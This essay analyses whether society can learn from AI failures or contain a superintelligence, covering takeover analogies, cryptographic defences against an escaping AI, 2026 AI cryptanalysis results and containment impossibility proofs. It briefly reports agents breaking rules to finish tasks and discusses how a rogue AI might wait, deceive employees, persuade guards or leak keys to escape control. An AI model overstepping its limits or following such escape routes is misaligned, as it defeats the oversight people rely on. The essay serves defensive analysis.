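People who expect a superintelligence to win quickly often cite the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. Atahualpa had an army of about 40,000 nearby and saw little to fear, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The Spaniards ambushed and captured him, collected a huge ransom in gold and executed him anyway. They took the capital, Cuzco, in 1533. Three years later Inca forces besieged them there. The Inca had learned a lot about fighting cavalry by then, but the Spaniards were too well established to dislodge.

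Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, discussed this case alongside two others, Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs and Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean. In each, a small force with somewhat better technology and experience beat a far larger population. The cases are good evidence that a group doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else combined to take over, though Kokotajlo warned that they prove nothing about AI.

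The analogy has several weaknesses. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed an emperor and his heir. Their deaths led to a civil war, and Pizarro found allies among the people it had divided. Critics of Kokotajlo's essay concluded that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, but he took trading ports, not an empire. The choice of cases also matters, since a collection of outnumbered expeditions that failed would give a different impression.

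A more important difference is that Pizarro came from outside, with his own ships and weapons. An AI starts out on its developers' computers, where they can copy it, inspect it, run it thousands of times in invented situations and cut its power. The Incas had no such access to the Spaniards. The analogy therefore fits an AI much better after it has escaped and gathered resources than while it is still in the laboratory.

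### How many failures people can afford

A calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose, for illustration, that society must live through five failures of powerful AI before it learns to control the technology. Let *q* be the chance that any one failure is unrecoverable. If the failures are independent, society survives all five with probability (1 − *q*)^5, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − *q*)^5. The last column gives the chance of ruin if safe experiments taught people enough that they needed only two real failures.

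| Chance *q* that a failure is unrecoverable | Chance of ruin over five failures | Chance of ruin over two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 23% | 10% |
| 13% | 50% | 24% |
| 30% | 83% | 51% |

Learning from harm is dangerous but might be worth it if *q* is 1%, and it's close to suicidal if *q* is 30%, even though any single failure would probably turn out fine. Yudkowsky compares the situation to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler who loses everything can't place another bet, however good its odds.

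*q* is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose it is 1% for the first failure and then 2%, 5%, 15% and 40% as AI becomes more capable. The total chance of ruin is 53%, but the chance of ruin in the first three failures is only about 8%. People would probably recover from all three, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the method was working. The recoveries of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the method will keep working. They are evidence about *q* for the models of 2026, and hardly anyone thought it was high for those.

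### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1988) argued that refusing to risk failure is itself dangerous. He compared anticipation, which means trying to prevent harm, with resilience, which means learning from harm how to recover in better shape. He called the extreme form of anticipation "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try anything new without first guaranteeing that it will do no harm.

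Such a rule requires a guarantee, but people can often get the knowledge they need for it only by trying the new thing. The rule also leaves them exposed to existing dangers that the new thing might have reduced. In Social Thought's interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, Wildavsky gave the example of chlorine in drinking water. Chlorine forms small amounts of chloroform, a weak carcinogen, so a strict rule against harm would forbid it, and far more people would then fall ill from dirty water. Safety and danger are usually found in the same things, and people have to find the better combinations by experience.

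Wildavsky also thought people are very bad at predicting which dangers will matter. He had asked around and read widely, looking for any important development in his lifetime that somebody had predicted, and found none. A society that tries to prevent every harm it can imagine will therefore spend much of its money on dangers that never arrive, and have less left for the ones that do. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky recommend building up resources that are useful against almost anything, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications. For instance, nobody had prepared for AIDS, but an existing biotechnology industry could start work on it.

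This is a serious objection to stopping AI development. A ban would delay any medicines AI might help discover, and it would prevent the small failures that show developers what to fix. It would also rest on the kind of prediction Wildavsky distrusted.

Wildavsky did accept prevention in some cases. He said in the interview that it is right when people know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that isn't worse than the disease. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) noted that Wildavsky preferred resilience even when people could predict a danger well but didn't know what to do about it. People can neither predict a superintelligence well nor say with confidence how to control one. Wildavsky's rule therefore favours trial and error against a superintelligence, where Bostrom says it can't work.

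Wildavsky acknowledged this problem in an earlier essay in The Public Interest, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978). He granted that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they couldn't recover. But he added that they can't prepare for every nightmare, because the possibilities are potentially limitless. That is a good reason to demand evidence before treating a danger as unrecoverable, but it doesn't show that resilience would work against a danger people really couldn't recover from.

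Wildavsky's theory also depends on small failures staying small. He held that a whole system becomes safer when its parts take risks, because the rest can learn from a part that fails. Short pointed out that this is much less true of large, tightly connected systems, where one failure can set off others. An escaped AI that could copy itself would be an extreme example. Wildavsky also argued that the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers, because society keeps getting safer while new hazards appear. Short thought this went too far. Society's safety record is also limited evidence here, because it necessarily comes from a society that has survived every hazard so far.

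### Weak, impatient or mistaken

Wildavsky's approach could still work against AI if rogue systems reveal themselves while they are weak, and there are several reasons to expect that some will. An AI might expect its developers to replace it within months, in which case a small chance of escaping now could look better than waiting. It might overestimate its chances. Or it might have no long-term plan and break a rule to finish its current task, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done in 2026. AIs can cause trouble before they are superintelligent, so the first ones to try will probably make mistakes.

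People see only the attempts they detect, which weakens this reply. Ten clumsy escapes wouldn't rule out a more careful AI that is still waiting. Retraining could even make matters worse if it removed an AI's habit of acting too early but not its goal of escaping. The optimists therefore need some reason to think that studying AIs that act too early will help investigators find those that wait.

### Whether there is time to learn

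The speed of AI progress matters because each repair takes time. If investigators need a year to understand a failure and developers release a much more capable model every three months, developers will have released four new models by the time the repair is ready. *The Problem*, an essay warning about superintelligence, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because increasing its computing power tenfold can be a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

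The best-known argument that AI's effects will arrive more slowly comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures based on the idea that superintelligent AI is hard to control would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. In slides on the same work, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades and that preparation for catastrophic risks is on track. If he is right, people would have many chances to notice failures and adapt.

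Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will arrive gradually. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that they conclude too quickly from this that AI is continuous with past technologies. Gradual effects give people more time, but they don't guarantee that lessons from those technologies still apply. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly argues that however smoothly AI improves, people must at some stage go from failures they can study to one that "kills the observer".

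In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with some of their best-known opponents, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. According to the article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the forecasters also expect continuous progress, but think it will accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research. A summary by Kapoor and colleagues reports that both sides agreed AI would behave mostly like a normal tool until then, and would still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. A year later each side had some evidence for its view, because AI had become very strong at mathematics but still did less well at office work.

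To show that learning from harm will fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need *q* to become large before people have learned enough from weaker systems. Besides showing that a superintelligence could win, they must show that AIs just below superintelligence would reveal too little, or that developers would move past them too fast to use what they learned. Narayanan and Kapoor need *q* to stay low, though not zero, for systems much more capable than today's, and they need development to be slow enough to leave time for repairs.

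OpenAI's September pause took far less time than the few months that can separate the leading American companies, which is a little evidence that a developer can, for now, close a known gap before its rivals get far ahead. This evidence will be less reassuring if AI research speeds up, or if a gap takes years to understand instead of days.

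## The case that physical and mathematical limits can keep a superintelligence out

A defence that takes years to repair is of little use against models that improve every few months. Slow repairs would matter much less if some defences stayed sound however intelligent the attacker became. In their 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that engineers can build such defences, because even a superintelligence is bound by the limits of computation, information and physics. It couldn't, for example, send a signal faster than light or extract information from a message that contains none.

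They offer this as a hypothesis for engineers to test and don't claim that anyone can build a perfect defence. It builds on earlier RAND work by Geist and Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). The relevant limits concern how many steps a calculation needs, what anyone can learn from a given set of data, and what anyone can do to the physical world. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) concludes that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if their systems depend on constraints it can't get around.

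This approach also lets defenders study how hard a system is to break without first measuring the attacker's intelligence. Pebblebed, an investment firm, points out that computer science has no concept of intelligence solid enough to prove theorems with, but does have a precise concept of how hard a problem is.

### Four layers of a defence

To see how the primitives, protocols, practices and threat models in Vermeer and Heitzenrater's scheme fit together, suppose a control room sends orders to a dam over a network. The primitive is a cipher, which stops anyone without the key from reading or writing orders. The protocol numbers each order so that the dam's controls will execute it only once. The practices include changing the key every month and never writing it on a note beside the screen. The threat model might be that attackers can read and alter everything on the network but can't enter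 the control room or the dam.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Without the numbering, for example, an attacker could record yesterday's order to open the gates and resend it today without breaking the cipher. If the attacker bribes a cleaner to photograph the key, the threat model was wrong, and the strength of the cipher no longer matters.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

The RAND paper illustrates the method with a story. Alice wants to send Bob a secret message, and an AI called AIvan wants to intercept it. AIvan gains more and more power, from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add a defence each time.

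If AIvan can break into connected computers and find the keys stored there, Alice and Bob move their keys to devices that never go online. While running, these devices still give off faint radio signals that a sensitive receiver might pick up, so Alice and Bob put them inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

AIvan might also attack the mathematics behind the encryption. People who have never met usually agree on a key by public-key encryption, in which anyone may know the key that locks a message but only the recipient has the key that unlocks it. A large quantum computer could break the most common versions, so Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, which rely on problems that have no known efficient solution even on a quantum computer. If they are worried that AIvan could discover new mathematics or physics, they instead use a one-time pad, a list of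 random digits that they both hold and use only once.

Each step forces AIvan to use more time, computing power or energy. It also makes communication harder for Alice and Bob, who by the end have to deliver the pad by hand before they can exchange messages.

### Why a one-time pad reveals nothing

Suppose Alice will send Bob one of four orders: 00 for wait, 01 for advance, 10 for retreat or 11 for surrender. They have already tossed a fair coin twice to make a secret two-bit key. Alice flips each bit of her message that lines up with a 1 in the key and leaves the rest alone. If her message is 01 and the key is 11, she sends 10. Bob flips the same bits back and reads 01.

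AIvan intercepts 10 and tries every possible key:

| Key AIvan tries | Message it produces | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | Retreat |
| 01 | 11 | Surrender |
| 10 | 00 | Wait |
| 11 | 01 | Advance |

All four keys were equally likely, so the intercepted bits don't favour any of the four orders. Write *m* for the message and *c* for what AIvan intercepts. Whatever the message, exactly one key in four turns it into *c*, so P(*c* | *m*) = 1/4 for every *m*, and P(*c*) is therefore 1/4 as well. By Bayes' rule,

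P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*) × (1/4) ÷ (1/4) = P(*m*).

If, before intercepting the message, AIvan thought there was a 70% chance of an advance, it should still think so afterwards. The same proof works for a message of any length, with 1/2^*n* in place of 1/4 for *n* bits. More computing power doesn't help, because AIvan has already tried every key and has no way to tell which one is right.

The proof holds only if the key is truly random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same key, AIvan can combine the intercepted texts so that the key cancels out, leaving a mixture of the two messages that a codebreaker can often separate. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a proposal for confining an AI with encryption, acknowledges that one-time pads failed in the Second World War despite the proof. Soviet printers, for instance,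 duplicated thousands of pad pages in 1942, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read parts of many messages.

Secrecy also doesn't stop tampering. If AIvan flips the first bit of Alice's 10 and passes on 00, Bob decodes it as 11 and surrenders. Alice can prevent this by adding a tag calculated from the message and an extra secret key. Mathematicians have proved that a long enough tag makes AIvan's chance of an undetected forgery as small as Alice likes, again regardless of its computing power.

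The same arithmetic can divide a key among three guards. Two guards get independent random strings, and the third gets the key with its bits flipped according to both strings. All three together can recover the key, but any two hold only random bits. AIvan would therefore need all three guards, but it might still persuade them all.

### The cost of trying every key

A one-time pad needs a new key as long as each message, and somebody has to deliver that key securely. Most encryption therefore reuses a short key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, uses keys of up to 256 bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key until one turned the intercepted text into something sensible, so defenders rely on that search needing more computing power than any real attacker has.

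Physics gives a rough idea of the expense. By a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*T ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Suppose a computer at room temperature (300 kelvin) erases only one bit for each key it tries:

- There are 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, keys.
- Each erased bit costs at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.
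- Trying every key therefore costs about 3 × 10^56 joules.
- The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second, so it would need about 3 × 10^22 years to supply the energy. That is roughly two trillion times the age of the universe.

Some of these assumptions favour the attacker, since testing a real key takes thousands of operations. Others favour the defender but hardly matter. For example, the attacker would on average find the key halfway through the search, and a computer running near the temperature of deep space would use about a hundredth of the energy.

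A more serious problem is that Landauer's principle applies only to computations that destroy information. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* mentions reversible computing, which in principle avoids this. Reversible computers would instead face Bremermann's limit, which Bhattacharya gives as about 1.36 × 10^50 operations per second for each kilogram of computer. At that limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth could try every 256-bit key in a little over two minutes. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but the possibility shows that the Sun calculation applies to computers of a kind people understand and isn't a law of nature against guessing 256-bit keys. Defenders could respond by designing a cipher with a 512-bit key. Trying every key would then take roughly 10^43 years, even if all the ordinary matter in the observable universe computed at Bremermann's limit.

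Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, finds the right key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, which is 2^128, or 3 × 10^38, for a 256-bit key. At Landauer's minimum for each step, the search would use only about 1% of the world's yearly electricity, so energy is no longer the obstacle, but time still is, because the steps have to follow one another. A machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 10^22 years. Sharing the work among many machines helps little, since a hundred machines are only ten times faster than one. Finishing within a century would take about 10^40 machines.

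Researchers have proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better than Grover's algorithm if all it can do is guess a key and check it, but they haven't proved that an attacker on AES is limited to this.

### Proved limits and assumed ones

The defences in Alice and Bob's story therefore depend on limits of very different quality:

| Defence | What it relies on | How well established it is |
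|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Every message fits the intercepted text equally well | Proved, whatever the attacker's computing power |
| AES with a 256-bit key | No method is much faster than trying the keys | Unproved, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher in 25 years |
| RSA, a common public-key cipher | Factoring the product of two large primes is hard | Unproved for ordinary computers, and false for a large quantum computer |
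| Post-quantum public-key ciphers | Certain problems about lattices or error-correcting codes are hard | Unproved, and fewer people have tested the newer ones |

Proofs that a problem is hard are also less useful to a defender than they seem. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that complexity theory mostly concerns methods that solve every case of a problem as the cases grow larger, so it doesn't rule out a trick that solves one particular case. A cipher needs a problem that is hard in almost every case, because an attacker who can solve nine cases out of ten will usually break it, however hard the worst case is. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that an AI wouldn't have to solve hard problems perfectly to be dangerous, because small advantages in intelligence can have large effects. This is a good objection to the claim that complexity will keep AI weak in general, but it matters less to Vermeer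 and Heitzenrater, who need only a few particular tasks to stay out of reach.

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, depending on which problems turn out to be hard. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) explains what each would mean for privacy. In the first three, attackers can efficiently solve any puzzle that a cipher could rely on, though a one-time pad would still work because it doesn't rely on a puzzle. In the fourth, Minicrypt, people can scramble data in ways that others can't reverse, so ciphers work between people who already share a key. But strangers can agree on a key while someone is listening only in the fifth world, Cryptomania. We appear to live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved it.

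Most experts are much more confident in symmetric (shared-key) ciphers than in public-key ones. There are many ways to scramble data thoroughly, and it would be surprising if one trick could undo them all. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quoted in AI Frontiers, calls symmetric encryption "so much nonlinear muddle". *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, compares designing such a cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Even much greater intelligence probably won't make these ciphers easy to break.

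Public-key encryption has to rely on mathematical structure, because the recipient needs a shortcut for unlocking the message. People have found only a handful of structures that allow this, and an attacker might find another way to use the same structure. AI Frontiers estimates that cryptography has only a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred working on any one kind of post-quantum cipher. AI can now examine these structures far more thoroughly than so few people could.

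### How the assumptions fared in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI had already begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review for a possible American standard. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but it would also make HAWK less efficient. Efficiency was its main attraction, so this would leave little reason to use it.

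In the post, the cryptographer was especially concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, since the model had only applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. A superintelligence could presumably do that and also invent new tools.

AES resisted attack much better. The same model sped up the best attack on a weakened version by a factor of 200 to 800, but that version scrambles the data 7 times instead of the usual 10 or more. The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of text chosen by the attacker. At 16 bytes a block, that is billions of times more data than the world produces in a year. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking that the result was correct.

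Other ciphers had smaller security margins. AI Frontiers reports that an attack developed with some help from AI and published in August appeared to bring McEliece, a post-quantum cipher nearly 50 years old, below the official security thresholds. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that researchers testing AI models on a collection of ciphers found a previously unknown error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. Defenders therefore can't rely on a security proof just because it has been published. Formal verification would catch such an error in the reasoning, but experts would still have to check that the theorem described the security they wanted.

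LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices, normally scrambles the data 24 times. The best published attack on a version that scrambles it only 13 times needed 2^98 pairs of texts, far too many to be practical. Anthropic's model found an attack on that version that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted texts and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic was still studying the details in July. The attack doesn't work on the full cipher, but it shows how quickly a safety margin can shrink.

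Experts had misjudged the security of post-quantum ciphers before AI was involved. According to AI Frontiers, one cipher, SIKE, passed early official tests, but in 2022 human researchers showed that an ordinary PC could break it in about an hour.

None of these 2026 attacks breaks a cipher in common use, but nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption are hard to solve. The main evidence that they are hard is that nobody has published an attack, which is weaker evidence that a superintelligence couldn't find one than that academics couldn't. AI Frontiers notes that intelligence agencies tend to keep such attacks secret, and a rogue AI would have the same reason to.

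AI Frontiers explains that if public-key encryption did collapse, defenders would still have digital signatures and shared-key ciphers in Minicrypt, so computers could still check that a software update was genuine. Strangers would need a trusted intermediary to give them keys, perhaps on something like a SIM card, and the intermediary could read their messages. That would be terrible for privacy but much less serious for a power company, which can hand keys to its own engineers in person.

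### Attacks that go round the cipher

Most attackers don't try to break a sound cipher. The flaws that Anthropic's model had earlier found in encryption software, for example, were mistakes programmers had made in using the ciphers. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum critique of the RAND paper, mainly objects that people of ordinary intelligence have already got around several of the safeguards RAND considers promising. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and a person can be tricked into opening a Faraday cage or giving away a password.

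People carried Stuxnet into the plant, because a plant's computers sometimes need new software, so it didn't have to overcome any law of physics. In RAND's terms, the practice failed even though the primitive held. That defends the theory, but the centrifuges were still damaged. A completely sealed computer would have been secure but of little use to the plant.

The critique also says that limiting bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave a system, may not help because an attacker may need very little bandwidth. Whether a limit helps depends on what the attacker wants to steal. A secret channel that leaks one bit a second would take about 250,000 years to copy a terabyte of model weights but just over four minutes to copy a 256-bit key.

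New science is a harder problem. The critique compares it to the invention of the atomic bomb, and suggests that an AI might even direct a large object from space at the Earth, which cryptography could not stop. The RAND story does allow AIvan to invent new physics, and a one-time pad would remain secure against any new way of computing. But the proof of the pad's security assumes that the key stays secret, and new physics might provide a way to read the key. Someone designing a strongbox in 1890 had no reason to line it with lead, because nobody discovered X-rays until 1895. Mathematical limits therefore protect information much better than they protect objects and people from weapons that nobody has imagined.

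The approach also takes time, even though it was supposed to avoid constant repairs. The critique quotes the RAND paper's requirement that experts evaluate and re-evaluate security "repeatedly and thoroughly", and objects that this could take years. Replacing a cipher takes even longer, 10 to 20 years by the estimate of the American standards agency NIST, according to AI Frontiers. Attackers can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them when they find a method. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* accepts that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. One-time pads and long symmetric keys depend on the fewest assumptions that a new discovery could overturn, so it makes sense to use them first for the systems whose failure would be worst.

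### Deny, delay and expose

Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply to such objections that they want safeguards that might "deny, delay, and expose" an attack, and that they never promised invulnerability. If an AI can't get in by computation alone, it has to try something that might fail and might be noticed, such as deceiving an employee. Gruetzemacher likewise recommends blocking attacks that are certain to work, so that only uncertain ones remain. His examples include robots whose hardware stops them working unless people regularly send a cryptographic authorisation, and power stations with a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network.

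Suppose a door has a random six-digit code, stops accepting codes after three wrong attempts and alerts a guard. An attacker who has to guess has a 3 in a million chance of getting in, because intelligence doesn't help in guessing a random number. More computing power doesn't help either, since every guess has to be entered at the door. If the door allowed unlimited attempts without an alarm, a child could eventually open it by trying every code.

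Detection matters even when the individual barriers are much weaker. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of being caught, and otherwise the attacker can try again. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. With only a 1% chance of being caught it is 50%, and with no chance of being caught the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. These figures assume that the defenders can stop an attacker they have caught, and that the attacker doesn't learn from its failures.

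A superintelligence would try to learn from its attempts and plan each one to avoid being caught, but planning has limits too. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny uncertainties grow until they make prediction impossible at any level of intelligence. If errors grow tenfold every day, measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only six days. An attacker therefore couldn't be certain how a long, complicated plan would turn out. But it might not need certainty, since it could correct its course along the way, as a driver does in gusty wind without forecasting each gust.

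The RAND paper concludes that defenders can reliably make AIvan's chance of success "vanishingly small", partly by requiring several people to approve anything important. If each of five people had a 10% chance of giving in, and their decisions were independent, all five would give in only once in 100,000 attempts. The critique calls this the stronger part of the paper but leaves open whether it's true. The calculation fails if one forged order from their boss would convince all five.

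## The case that containment is impossible in principle

Some computer scientists argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent AI will stay contained, because of a limit on computation that Alan Turing discovered in the 1930s. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues set out the best-known version of this argument in a 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published under the same title in 2021. One of their institutes, part of the Max Planck Society, announced it to the public under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is correct, but it shows much less than either title suggests.

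### Programs that never stop

The halting problem is to find a method that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

A method for telling whether any given program eventually stops would settle some open problems in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but nobody has proved it. It's easy to write a program that tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops only if it finds an even number that isn't such a sum. Anyone who could tell whether this program stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

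Turing showed that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, you could write another program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. Contrary runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer about it, so H can't be right in every case.

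### A program that does harm only if it stops

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm-checker. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people. With a perfect harm-checker, containment would be simple, because a guard could run whatever passed and block everything else. The proof that it can't exist goes like this:

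1. Take any program at all, such as the Goldbach search.
2. Write a second program that runs the search and then, if the search ever stops, opens a dam's gates and floods the town below.
3. The search is only a calculation and can't hurt anybody, so the second program is harmful if the search stops and harmless if it doesn't.
4. Give the second program to the harm-checker. Its answer reveals whether the search stops.
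5. The same trick works for every other program, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that nothing can, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

Most of the programs the proof covers have nothing to do with AI. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on input as complicated as the state of the world. Judging the AI would then mean judging every program it might run, and no single method can do that.

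They also conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. This relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 extension of Turing's result, which they take to mean that no method can detect any property that some programs have and others lack. But the theorem covers only properties of the answers a program gives. It doesn't cover a program's length, for example, which anyone can check by counting lines, and intelligence might also depend on how quickly a program answers. Fox (2024) analyzed this formally in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* and concluded that Rice's theorem doesn't in general settle whether a machine is intelligent or contained. People can also observe some abilities, such as consistently beating them at chess, without reading a program's code.

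### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that no single method can correctly judge every program, which leaves open whether a particular program can be judged. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this with mathematics, where we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable, and engineers routinely predict what much longer programs will do.

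A problem that no method can solve in general can still be solved in particular cases, as one of the paper's own examples has since shown. A "busy beaver" is a very simple imaginary computer that writes the most symbols before stopping of any machine its size. No method can identify the busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that even for machines with five internal states nobody knew the answer, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of them. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still impossible to solve, and larger machines are much harder.

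The theorem also doesn't show that a physical barrier must fail. Step 3 of the proof assumes that a calculation cut off from the world is harmless. If the flooding program runs on a computer with no connection to the dam, the town is safe whether or not Goldbach was right, and nobody has to predict what the program will do. The limit matters only when somebody wants to let the useful results out and keep the harmful ones in. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment that way because an AI that can never affect anything is no use to its owner.

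Real computers also have limited memory, unlike Turing's imaginary ones, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has only 2^*n* possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^*n* steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. But this doesn't help in practice, because with one kilobyte of memory the wait could be about 10^2466 steps.

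CSER mainly objects to the added assumption that the AI runs arbitrary programs. Developers could build an AI that doesn't, and a sensible AI would have little reason to run most programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, slowly, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. This objection has weakened more since 2021 than the rest of CSER's reply, because AI agents now spend much of their time writing and running new programs. CSER also concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, which is a more serious worry than the theorem for anyone trying to contain an AI.

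### Refusing whatever nobody can verify

An ideal harm-checker would always finish, never approve a harmful program and never refuse a harmless one. The theorem rules out achieving all three at once, but a checker can give up one of them. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, told the Max Planck Society that a containment algorithm might run on without an answer, and nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat. The standard solution is a time limit. The checker refuses any program it hasn't proved safe within, say, an hour.

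Such a checker will refuse some harmless programs, including the flooding program if Goldbach's conjecture is true but the checker can't prove it. Little would be lost by refusing that program. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that even in the best case there will be some error in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but a cautious checker can limit its errors to refusing harmless programs.

Programmers already use checkers like this. A comment on *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of type checkers, which reject a program before it runs unless they can show that its parts fit together. In some languages, such as Coq, every program that passes is certain to stop. Programmers using these languages have to write programs in a form the checker can verify, and it rejects some harmless programs.

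The main disagreement is over how much usefulness a superintelligence would lose if it were restricted enough for engineers to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues think it would lose too much. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that an AI meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be restricted in this way. That may be true, but it's a prediction about engineering that the proof doesn't support.

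Later impossibility results also depend on strict definitions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that if a system never makes a false claim, and people rely on this, it can't solve some problems that a person can easily solve. It therefore isn't artificial general intelligence, which the paper defines as always matching or exceeding human ability. But it could still be far better than any human at designing vaccines. Haider, a philosopher, argues that complete control, defined as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable, but a guard who refuses anything unproved doesn't need full predictability.

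### Making the AI prove its work is safe

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using this kind of refusal across a whole society. The plan relies on "proof-carrying code", a 1990s idea in which each program comes with a mathematical proof that running it will satisfy certain written rules. Computer chips, drones and machines that make DNA would contain secure hardware that checks the proof and stops them from operating without one. A terrorist group trying to make and spread a virus would then be blocked at every stage, from designing it with AI to releasing it with drones. An AI may write the program and its proof, but people must prevent it from controlling the proof-checker.

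The plan relies on proofs usually being far easier to check than to find. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, someone looking for it faces 10^100 possible sequences, but someone checking it has to look at only 100 steps. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines long, so a programmer could read all of it in an afternoon. The person using it doesn't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it. However intelligent an AI is, it can't produce a valid proof of something false.

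Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AI. They argue that if a computer system has no proof of safety, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful enough AI may find it. Their argument goes too far, because a weakness can exist without being much use to an attacker. For example, an attacker could guess a door code by luck, but a limit on attempts makes that very unlikely.

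Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, allow for guarantees of that kind. They describe three parts that any such guarantee needs:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

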